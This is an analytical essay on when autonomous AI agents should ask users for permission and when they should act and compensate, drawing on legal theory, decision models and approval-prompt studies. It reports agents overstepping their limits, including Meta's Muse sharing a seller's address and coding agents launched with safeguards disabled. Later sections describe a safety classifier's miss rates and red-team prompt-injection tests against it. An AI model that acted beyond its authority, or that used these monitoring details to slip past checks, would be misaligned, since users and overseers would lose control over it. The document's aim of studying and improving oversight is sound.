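# Ask-permission and act-and-compensate designs for autonomous AI agents

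## The two designs and the legal idea behind them

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone instead of only writing text. It can spend money, delete data, send messages or sign up for services. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) distinguish agents from chatbots by their power to change things in the world. An agent acts on its own mistakes, while a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it. One of their real examples is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

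The company that builds or operates the agent (the provider) can deal with such mistakes in two broad ways. It can require the agent to get consent before acting, or it can let the agent act and arrange for someone to make up for any harm the agent's mistakes cause.

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a Friday flight for at most $300, and the agent picks one that costs $280 but leaves on Saturday.

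1. The agent stops before paying and shows the user the date, the airline and the price. The user spots "Saturday" and says no, and no money moves. (If the user taps yes without reading, the agent books the wrong flight with the user's consent, and asking has done no good.)
2. The agent pays at once and sends a receipt. The user spots "Saturday" that evening and complains, and the provider refunds the fare.

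The first agent has an *ask-permission design*, which means it must have consent before it takes a consequential action. Users don't want a prompt before every web search, so it matters which actions count as consequential. The second agent has an *act-and-compensate design*, which means it may act without specific consent, under an arrangement to compensate for the harm if it makes a mistake. Because this arrangement is part of the definition, an agent that books a flight without asking and leaves the user to resolve any problem with the airline has neither design.

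Both designs protect the user, but not necessarily third parties, meaning anyone affected who is neither the user nor the provider. Riedl and Desai complain that computer science has given third parties too little thought. Suppose the booking in the story includes a friend's ticket, and the agent passes the friend's passport details to a dubious resale site. The friend has not consented just because the user approved, and a refund to the user does not compensate the friend. A provider could promise to compensate the friend too, but that would be a separate promise.

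A similar case occurred in September 2026 with Muse, Meta's consumer agent. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Muse handled a Facebook Marketplace listing for a man named Matt Robb. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that someone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or relied on authorisation Robb had already given. Robb was the user, but anyone who shared his home would have been a third party, with no say in whether a stranger came even if Muse had asked Robb first.

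### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

The choice between asking first and paying afterwards is much older than software. Its standard vocabulary comes from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972), which *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed* (Kennedy and Fisher, 2006) ranks among the most influential legal essays of the twentieth century. When two people's interests clash, the state has to decide whose interest prevails. Calabresi and Melamed call what the winner gets an *entitlement*, which the state must then decide how to protect. They distinguish three kinds of protection, all of which can apply to the same house, such as one belonging to a man called Taney.

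Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. If Marshall wants Taney's house, he has to make an offer, and Taney can refuse any offer, however generous.

Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy the thing without consent if they pay a price set by a court or other public body. The government can take Taney's house by eminent domain (compulsory purchase), even if he would have held out for more. Car accidents are a common example. A driver cannot negotiate the price of an injury with every pedestrian beforehand, so the law lets people drive and makes them pay damages for injuries they cause. Kennedy and Fisher add that this covers negligent drivers but not those who run somebody over on purpose.

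An *inalienability rule* forbids the transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. If Taney signs away his house while drunk, his signature does not count.

So the rule that protects a house depends on what is happening to the house. Calabresi and Melamed make the same point about kidneys in a footnote. A society that forbids people to sell a kidney will probably still make a driver who destroys one pay compensation.

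### How well the idea fits agents

An ask-permission design protects the money in the user's account with something like a property rule, because the agent cannot spend it on this flight until the user accepts the flight and its price. An act-and-compensate design protects the money with something like a liability rule.

Inalienability has a rough counterpart too, in things an agent may not do even with the user's blessing. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase is blocking agents from shopping with its customers' credit cards when the customers themselves hand over the card. Their consent makes no difference. (The counterpart is rough because a bank made this rule rather than a state, and the customer can still buy the same flight by hand.)

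The legal idea fits AI agents worst on delegation. Taney has delegated nothing to the driver who hits him, whereas the user has told the agent to find a flight and spend up to $300. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a much vaguer order, to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora with "some beach time but also some cool experiences", and software that books and pays for everything within the hour. That user has arguably consented to all of the bookings, despite seeing none of them in advance.

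"Without consent" therefore covers two different situations. The user gave the agent an instruction but didn't consent to this particular purchase, so any dispute will be about how far the instruction reached, a question the law of agency addresses through its doctrine of authority. A stranger hasn't consented to anything. An act-and-compensate design is much easier to defend to the user than to the stranger.

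The price is also set differently. In Calabresi and Melamed's definition, an organ of the state sets it. When a provider promises refunds, the provider writes the terms and users accept them when they sign up, so what looks like a liability rule is also a contract. Again, this is true only of users, since the friend whose passport details were leaked was never shown any terms.

It is also unclear whether the agent is more like the thief or the driver in Calabresi and Melamed's article. They ask why the law punishes a thief but often only requires a driver who causes an accident to pay damages, and their answer depends on who could have bargained first. The thief knew what he was going to take and from whom, so he could have made an offer, whereas the driver knew only that he was going to drive. An agent at the checkout resembles the thief because it has one identifiable owner to deal with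 and can reach that owner with a single message. But it also resembles the driver, because it has no sign that this booking, out of hundreds, is the one with the wrong date. Which resemblance matters more depends partly on how much of the user's time and attention the message takes.

### Preventing, undoing, paying and punishing

Four things are easy to confuse here, partly because a single feature of a product can do two of them at once.

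*Preventing* the harm means that the agent never books the Saturday flight. Asking permission is one way to do that, and a hard limit is another. If the payment service refuses any charge above $300, the agent cannot make a $400 mistake, and nobody has to answer a question. The agent can still make the $280 mistake. Desai and Riedl base part of their argument on technical controls like this, which companies can build into APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another's services.

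*Undoing* comes after the mistake, as when an airline cancels a ticket, puts the seat back on sale and returns the fare. This is called a *compensating action*, a misleading term because it need not involve compensation in the ordinary sense. Some actions cannot be reversed; for example, a cancellation would not have made the buyer forget Matt Robb's address.

*Paying* covers the *residual loss*, which is whatever remains after recovery. If the airline returns $240 of the $280 and keeps the rest as a fee, the residual loss is $40, plus any other harm the mix-up caused the user. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) separates recovery from payment in a contract that must be in place before the agent acts. The contract names the recovery operation, the kind of residual loss it covers, the rule for calculating the payout, and a *bond*, which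 is money locked up in advance to pay victims. In the worked example, the agent deletes something in a database. The system first attempts the recovery, and the payout depends on the result. The bond must cover the largest payout the contract could require, so good recovery tools reduce payouts but don't by themselves reduce the amount of money locked up.

*Punishing* is different again, and Calabresi and Melamed explain why by answering a beginning student's question about why the law doesn't just charge a robber the value of what he took. One reason is that some thieves aren't caught. If a thief takes $300 each time and the police catch him one time in four, he would pay back an average of $75 per theft. But Calabresi and Melamed would want a heavier penalty even if the police caught every thief. A court can only estimate what a thing was worth to its owner, and a thief who could always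 pay afterwards would be turning property rules into liability rules whenever it suited him. So they add what they call an "undefinable kicker" to the charge, to deter people from trying.

The same reasoning applies to an agent whose provider has promised that it will always ask. If the agent books without asking and the provider refunds the user in full, the user is no poorer but has still lost the chance to say no. If a refund were the worst a provider ever faced, it could swap one design for the other after the fact, and its promise to ask would be worth very little. It is less obvious whom to punish. Riedl and Desai point out that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, and that software cannot. Any deterrent would have to work on the people and companies behind the software.

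### Products that mix the designs

The consumer agents now on the market mostly ask first, with some compensation as a fallback. Meta's Muse can keep comparing gifts after the user closes the app, but GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that it must get the user's approval before each purchase. Linking a shop or storing card details beforehand does not remove that step.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's personal agents, called dots. Every purchase requires a security check, and the buyer keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a method such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). The wallet still required approval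 when it reached a cheaper subscription tier in December, according to *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026). With either company's agent, the user should be able to catch the Saturday flight before paying for it. A user who approves it anyway may have trouble persuading a card company that someone else made the error. This balance may not last, since Steele also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

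American Express leaned further towards compensation in April 2026, when it promised, as a future benefit, to protect cardholders from charges caused by the errors of AI agents registered with it. Under the terms in *The next generation of commerce*, the user approves a statement of what the agent is to buy, and the agent sends it to American Express. If the user approved a Friday flight and the agent books one for Saturday, the purchase counts as an agent error. The user must first try to return the ticket to the airline, where that is possible. The protection then covers the full amount of the transaction and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused.

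Consent and compensation depend on each other in this product. The user has no claim without an approved statement, and a reviewer must be able to check that statement, as with "Friday, at most $300." American Express warns that claims may fail if the request was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples, so a user who asked for the best flight might not be compensated for a bad one. The terms also cover only charges, so a user who missed a Friday evening meeting probably could not claim for it.

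Researchers have proposed combining the two designs more tightly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) starts with guarantees meant to stop an agent from breaking its commitments, then addresses the assumptions they still depend on. Before signing, the parties can write down each remaining assumption, who is responsible for it and what happens if it turns out to be false. For instance, a mismatch between the payments an agent ordered and the payment service's statements might trigger a refund from reserved funds. This works only for failures that show up in the records. For other failures, the parties need more evidence or must openly accept the risk.

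Arrangements like these have five parts, and something can go wrong with the $300 flight in any of them. First, someone has to decide whether the agent should ask before booking. Second, someone has to record what the user agreed to, perhaps as a *mandate*, a signed record of what the agent may buy and within what limits. Third, if the booking is wrong, the airline or the provider has to undo as much of it as it can. Fourth, there has to be money to cover the loss that remains. The provider can set it aside beforehand, either as a bond or in *escrow*, where a neutral party holds it and releases it only on stated conditions, or it can insure itself against its agents' mistakes. Fifth, the user has to make a claim, which means showing that the instruction was for Friday and the ticket was for Saturday.

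## When asking is worth its cost

Whether an agent should ask before it books a flight depends partly on four quantities: the chance *e* that the booking is wrong, the loss *L* if it is, the chance *q* that a user who is asked catches the error, and the burden *c* of asking, which is mostly the user's time and attention.

If the agent books without asking, the expected loss (the average over many such bookings) is e × L. If it asks first, the user bears the cost c every time and still suffers the errors that slip past, so the expected cost is c + e × (1 − q) × L. Subtracting the second amount from the first shows that asking pays when

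e × q × L > c.

Suppose the agent gets 2% of bookings wrong, a wrong booking costs the user $300 (the $280 fare plus $20 for the inconvenience), and answering a prompt costs $1. If the user catches nine errors in ten, each prompt saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × $300 = $5.40, so it is worth sending. If the user approves almost without looking and catches one error in ten, each prompt saves only $0.60 and isn't worth sending, even though the agent, the flight and the possible loss are the same. With these numbers, asking is worth its cost only if the user catches more than one error in six.

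Whether to ask depends on the size of the loss multiplied by q, a fact about people that someone has to measure.

The formula is rough. It omits the cost of users rejecting correct bookings. If they refuse one good booking in fifty, at a cost of $20 each time, that adds about $0.39 to the cost of every prompt. It also omits the cost of fixing an error caught in time. L has to be the loss that remains after any money is recovered. If the airline gives back $240, L falls to $60, and a prompt to the careful user saves only $1.08.

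### What compensation does to the sum

Now suppose the provider promises to pay the user an amount K whenever the booking is wrong. The user's own reason to want a prompt shrinks to e × q × (L − K). The provider, which now pays K, gains a reason worth e × q × K. For the careful user, the split looks like this:

| Compensation K | User saves per prompt | Provider saves per prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
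| $0 | $5.40 | $0 | $5.40 |
| $240 | $1.08 | $4.32 | $5.40 |
| $300 | $0 | $5.40 | $5.40 |

The total never changes, because the payment moves the loss without removing it. Somebody is still $300 poorer after a wrong booking.

The payment does change the provider's incentives. Steven Shavell, a legal economist at Harvard, describes liability as implicit insurance for accident victims that puts risk on the people who might injure them. A provider that carries this risk has a reason to build a better agent. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% saves it $3 per booking without any permission prompts.

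But the provider also decides when to prompt, and the user supplies the attention. A provider that owes the full $300 saves $0.60 by prompting even the careless user, so it will send the prompt even though it takes $1 of the user's attention. The fully covered user has no financial reason to read it, which probably lowers q further.

This gets much worse if, under the fine print, tapping yes cancels the right to compensation. The provider then avoids the full $6 it would otherwise expect to pay per booking, whether or not the user catches anything. The careless user, who was fully covered before the prompt appeared, now bears $5.40 of expected loss and spends $1 worth of attention, for a total of $6.40.

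When K is smaller than L, a provider may stop asking even though prompts prevent more loss than they cost. Suppose the wrong flight also costs the user a $700 job, and the provider's promise covers only $300. (American Express's promise, which covers only charges, has a similar gap.) A prompt to the careful user now prevents $18 of expected loss, but only $5.40 of that is the provider's. If each prompt costs the provider $6 in lost business, a provider that counts only its own costs will stop asking. This avoids $7 in costs per prompt, including the user's $1, but allows $18 in expected losses.

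Harm to third parties has the same effect, even when the provider refunds the user in full. In the case of the friend whose passport details the agent sent to a dubious site, suppose a bad booking costs the user $300 and the friend $400. A prompt that catches 90% of such bookings is worth $12.60. If the provider refunds only the user, $7.20 of that value goes to the friend, who neither designs the prompt nor answers it.

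All of this assumes the provider can pay K, but a small company facing many claims at once may be unable to.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

An agent can also do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) compares all three options for LookOut, a scheduling assistant that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read the email the user had open, estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

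Horvitz gives each option two utilities (values on a scale from 0 to 1), one for the case where the user has the goal in question and one for the case where the user doesn't. The expected utility of an option is p times the first plus (1 − p) times the second. Here is an invented set for an agent that suspects its user wants a particular flight:

| Option | User wants the flight | User doesn't want it |
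|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Book | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Asking is slightly worse than booking if the user wants the flight, because it wastes a moment, and far better if the user doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants the flight, doing nothing and asking tie when 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p), which gives p = 25%. Asking and booking tie at about 86%. So the agent should do nothing below 25%, ask between the two thresholds, and book above 86%.

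These thresholds vary with circumstances. Horvitz points out that the threshold for acting is higher when the user is focused on other work, because an unwanted action then does more damage, and lower when the user is rushed, because inaction then does more harm. Easy cancellation would also lower the threshold. If it raised the value of an unwanted booking from 0 to 0.5, the threshold for booking would drop from 86% to 50%.

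A payment from the provider would raise that same number. The user would no longer mind the mistake, but the provider would have lost money. An agent that weighed only its user's utilities would ignore that loss and treat compensated mistakes as nearly harmless.

The rule e × q × L > c is Horvitz's upper threshold expressed in dollars. Since e = 1 − p, the agent should book without asking only when p exceeds 1 − c/(q × L), which is 99.6% for the careful user and 96.7% for the careless one. An agent that is 98% sure should therefore ask the careful user but not the careless one. It is slightly uncomfortable that the agent asks less often when the user is less likely to notice a mistake. More prompts wouldn't help the careless user much, but a clearer prompt or a refundable ticket might.

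Horvitz also worked on making requests less disruptive. He measured how long people liked to spend on a message before accepting help, found that they wanted more time with longer ones, and had LookOut wait accordingly. When the program couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. A travel agent might similarly hold a seat without paying for it.

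### When damages can beat consent

Requiring consent can be burdensome even when asking takes no effort, because a stranger might haggle, whereas a user has no reason to haggle with their own agent. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, argue that liability rules do better than property rules for some important externalities (harms to people outside a deal, such as pollution), even when a court has only limited information about the harm.

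Suppose, for example, that a delivery company's agent wants to park a van across a resident's driveway for an hour. The hour is worth $10, $90 or $200 to the company, with equal probability. It costs the resident $20 or $100, also with equal probability. Each side knows only its own amount. All the court knows about this resident is that the average harm is $60.

Under a liability rule with damages of $60, the company parks when the hour is worth $90 or $200 and stays away when it is worth $10. Sometimes it parks for a $90 gain and does $100 of harm, a small mistake with a net loss of $10.

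Under a property rule, the resident names a price, and the company accepts any price up to what the hour is worth to it. If a resident who would lose only $20 asks for $90, the company accepts two times in three, and the resident's average profit is $46.67. If the resident asks for $200, the company accepts one time in three, but the average profit is $60. So the resident asks for $200, and the company refuses whenever the hour is worth $90 to it, although a price between $20 and $90 would have benefited both. A resident who would lose $100 also asks for $200.

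| Rule | Average net benefit per case |
|---|---|
| No parking at all | $0 |
| The company parks freely | $40.00 |
| Consent, with the resident naming a price | $46.67 |
| Damages of $60 | $56.67 |
| Everyone knows everything | $58.33 |

The court doesn't need to know how much the company wants the space, because a $60 charge makes the company use that knowledge itself. The court's lack of this knowledge costs less than $2 per case.

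This result is fragile, because consent would achieve the full $58.33 and beat damages if residents quoted their true losses. In *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again*, Hylton (2006) also makes the choice of rule depend on how well bargaining works. He prefers the property rule where people can bargain easily and always reach a deal, and the liability rule where they can't bargain at all and some takers value the thing more than its holders do. Where they can meet but often fail to agree, the choice depends on whether failed bargains cost more than failing to protect the thing's value to its holder.

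The driveway case also has that second cost. A resident who loses $100 and receives $60 is $40 short. Hylton cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's objection that people who expect above-average harm will spend money to protect themselves if damages cover only the average. The company parks on two of every three requests, so this resident would pay up to about $27 per request to keep vans out, and would sometimes block a van whose hour of parking was worth $200.

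The average also has to be roughly right. If the court set damages at $5, the company would park even when the hour was worth $10, as it would if parking were free.

Kaplow and Shavell limit the scope of their argument, and they also set out to explain why the law generally relies on property rules to stop people from taking others' possessions. The money in a user's account looks more like a possession than like clean air. The agent can ask its user in one message, and the user won't hold out for a better price, so this is close to Hylton's easy case for consent. Damages look better for scattered strangers whom the agent could never bargain with one by one.

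This is in tension with the point that an act-and-compensate design is easier to defend to a user than to a stranger. The table adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the resident who is $40 short can fairly reply that the company's gains don't make up for her loss.

### Where to stop in a long task

Booking a trip takes many steps, and an early error can spoil the later ones, so a designer has to decide where in the sequence the agent should ask. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began *When Should Users Check?* by watching eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, including travel planning and online shopping. In one example of a common kind of error, the agent's activity list recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

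Most participants dealt with errors the same way. They looked at the final result (confirmation), went back through the history from the start to find the first bad step (diagnosis), told the agent what to change (correction), and waited while it repeated the work from there (redo). Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. But checking every step was no better, and one participant said they would rather do the task themselves.

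Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a scheduling problem. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes at step *j*. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × best(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + best(m−1)].

The sum runs over every step *m* where the first error could occur, and *best(x)* is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step *x*. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that the first error comes at the third step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The algorithm starts from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each earlier step.

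In one five-step example, the steps succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time, and each confirmation, diagnosis or redo takes one unit of time. After verifying step 1, the user should check again at steps 2, 3 and 5. Checks should be closer together where errors are likely and farther apart where confirming takes longer. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule has a check at nearly every step when steps succeed 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when they succeed 99% of the time.

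To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a check only at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation was 38% quicker because they reviewed only the latest steps.

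The benefit depended heavily on when the agent went wrong. Scheduled checks reduced the time taken by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late errors. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the model's settings gave each task only about a one-in-three chance of coming out right. The simulation with 99% reliable steps suggests that the savings would shrink with an agent that rarely errs.

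A bigger problem for an agent that spends money is that the model measures only time. With 16 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, about 15% of tasks still contain an error, and the only check comes after the last step. That is fine for a shopping cart the user can still edit, but too late if the last step is paying for a nonrefundable flight. Zhou and colleagues list rescheduling fees for a wrong flight among the costs they left out, and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be. In the flight example, the obvious place for such a check is just before payment.

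### What expected cost leaves out

Unlike the rule e × q × L > c, a mandatory check applies however accurate the agent is estimated to be. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, includes two such limits in its decision model. The agent can stay silent, ask, offer help that the user can reject (such as a draft), or act, and it picks the most valuable option that the limits allow.

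The first limit in Tang and colleagues' model is permission. A ledger records what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when, and only verified consent can add to it. The agent's guess that the user would agree doesn't count as permission, and no expected benefit makes up for the lack of it. Under the simple formula, an agent that was 99.9% sure of a $300 booking would go ahead, because a prompt would save at most $0.30 on average. Under Tang and colleagues' model, it would still have to ask if the ledger didn't cover the purchase.

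The second limit caps the chance of a severe loss. Suppose an action has one chance in 10,000 of costing the user $50,000. The expected loss is $5, less than the $6 at stake in the flight example, and a prompt to the careless user would save only $0.50. A provider might still decide that no action may carry more than one chance in 100,000 of losing over $10,000. The agent then can't take this action, even with the user's permission, unless new information, such as the user's answer to a question, lowers the risk enough. This limit resembles an inalienability rule more than a property rule.

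Tang and colleagues also assign a value to waiting, because an agent that stays silent now can learn more and step in later. They note that a question yields no useful information if the answer can't change what the agent believes, is allowed to do or will do next, as with "Shall I look for flights?" when the user has just asked for flights. They treat Horvitz's analysis as a special case, and warn that a fixed threshold can go wrong when the actions differ. An agent that is equally sure about two tickets may have good reason to ask before booking the nonrefundable one but book the other without asking.

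If an agent estimates e, its own chance of error, overconfidence will make it skip the questions it most needs to ask. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes informed abstention, in which a check outside the model, rather than the model's confidence, determines when to pause. The check pauses the agent when the next operation lacks something it requires. This may be information, as when a manager asks for a bonus for "Sarah" without saying which Sarah or how much. It may also be confirmation that an earlier step worked, or the user's approval of a binding commitment.

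The right response depends on what the agent is missing. If it doesn't know which Friday the user meant, it should ask. If the payment page froze and the agent can't tell whether it has already bought the ticket, it should first look for a confirmation, which requires nothing from the user, and hand the problem to the user if it finds no clear answer. If it lacks only approval, it should state exactly what it is about to buy and wait.

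Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that current tests discourage agents from stopping to ask. They cite earlier work showing that some graders for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card. An agent trained on those scores has no incentive to stop rather than leak the card.

The tests of these checks covered seven models and 144 simulated scenarios from personnel management and computer operations. Something necessary was missing in 120 scenarios, and the other 24 were safe controls in which the user had supplied it. With the checks in place, the agents blocked 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous actions and completed 75% to 92% of the authorised ones. Written instructions to be careful worked much less evenly. They raised GPT-4o's blocking rate from 53.3% to 83.3%, but cut the share of authorised tasks it completed from 79.2% to 4.2%,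 or one task out of 24.

These results are encouraging for ask-permission designs because they suggest that software can make an agent stop at the right moment. But the scenarios were simulated and no real users read the approval requests, so the results can't be used to estimate q.

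## Approval prompts and how people answer them

Whether a prompt is worth sending depends heavily on *q*, the chance that a user catches the error when asked. The most direct evidence on *q* comes from coding agents, whose users may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

### What current agents stop to ask about

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, started out asking about almost everything that could change something. Its default settings, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, required approval for every file write and every shell command. (A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, and it can do anything from listing a folder to erasing it, so deletions came under the same rule.)

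Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks for approval depending on where an action takes place. By default it works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands that stay inside the boundary. Anything beyond that needs approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 crossed the boundary, often for something as routine as a network request.

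Where an action takes place is only a rough guide to how much harm it could do. Under these rules, Codex must ask before fetching Google's home page, but it could apparently destroy a day's work inside its own folder without asking.

Consumer agents mostly decide when to ask based on the kind of action. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says Muse will check with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users also choose what each connection allows, such as whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it. A separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the user when needed. But Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse can complete "low-risk" tasks without sign-off, so whether the user is asked depends largely on what counts as low-risk. A reply to a buyer on Marketplace,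 for example, can give away someone's address even though it is neither an email nor a purchase.

Users of OpenAI's dots choose what the agent may do on its own, according to the company's *Getting started with your dot*. Approval can also apply to actions other than purchases. In an example from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, also by OpenAI, a dot finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

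Logins work differently because one approval covers a lot of later activity. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user checks the web address and approves a saved login once. The dot then stays signed in, possibly for days, until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic attributes these high rates to *approval fatigue*, in which people who see too many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

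A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are approving prompts without reading them. If an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, a user who judges every prompt correctly will approve 98% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it gets.

Many users avoid prompts by allowing commands in advance or switching off permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by hand that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program written in Python or another common language, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among Codex users at OpenAI, including one that always let Codex launch another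 copy of itself with the safeguards disabled.

The formula for when to ask leaves out the possibility that a prompt will finally annoy someone into switching off all the others. That does much more harm than taking up a minute of their attention.

### The planted command

Measuring q requires planting an error and seeing who catches it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

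Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with its classifier's decisions on the same commands. The classifier is an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

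| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, about 5%, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Those 116 commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

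Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is probably due to fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the planted command was randomized. If it wasn't, some of the drop may come from testers who rushed from the start and so reached their fiftieth prompt sooner.

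If users catch 13.6% of errors (q), the $300 flight prompt saves 0.02 × 0.136 × $300, or about $0.82. That is less than the $1 it costs in attention, so the agent shouldn't send it. At the early-session rate of 17%, the prompt saves $1.02, slightly more than it costs, and after 50 prompts it saves $0.30. At a q of 13.6%, a $1 prompt is worth sending only when a mistake would cost more than about $370.

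Applying a number from shell commands to flights is a stretch. Anyone who needs to travel on Friday can recognise the word "Saturday", but reading a long command takes some expertise, and hardly anyone approves fifty flights in an afternoon. However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a Saturday flight at a good price looks normal. Techlicious expects people to click through Muse's requests as well, since they use an agent to skip the busywork.

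### How far to trust the numbers

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the same post that made the classifier the default. The testers also had little to lose. An engineer whose own database is at risk has a much better reason to read the prompt than someone paid to work on a stranger's code in a throwaway environment. (The testers did know that they were under evaluation, which might have made them more careful than usual.)

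So q may well be higher than 13.6% for people's own projects. But even if engineers working on their own code caught four times as many of these commands, they would catch about 54%, compared with 89% for the classifier.

A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so it also matters how often it blocks harmless actions. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That rate is low enough to rule out indiscriminate blocking, at least for the version in that test.

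Anthropic also studied real use, where users, unlike testers, have something at stake. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live company database. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

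These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. Suppose each method handles 10,000 sessions and 6 in each group end in serious harm, so the two are equally safe. If the safety systems flag 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the others, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic reported. There is no evidence that this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing the number of sessions in each group. Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

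Anthropic brought in outsiders for some of its other tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded with the classifier on. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when it was off.

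In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison agrees that constantly answering approval prompts won't keep anyone safe. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He is particularly worried about instructions that look routine, such as a software package with instructions for the agent to download files using a tool that secretly steals data.

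### How a classifier answers for the user

Anthropic calls this arrangement *auto mode*. Edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run without a check. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a one-word answer and blocks when in doubt. If it blocks, the model reasons through the same material more carefully and may reverse the decision. In Anthropic's early tests, the quick filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the second stage raised the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions let through, from 6.6% to 17%.

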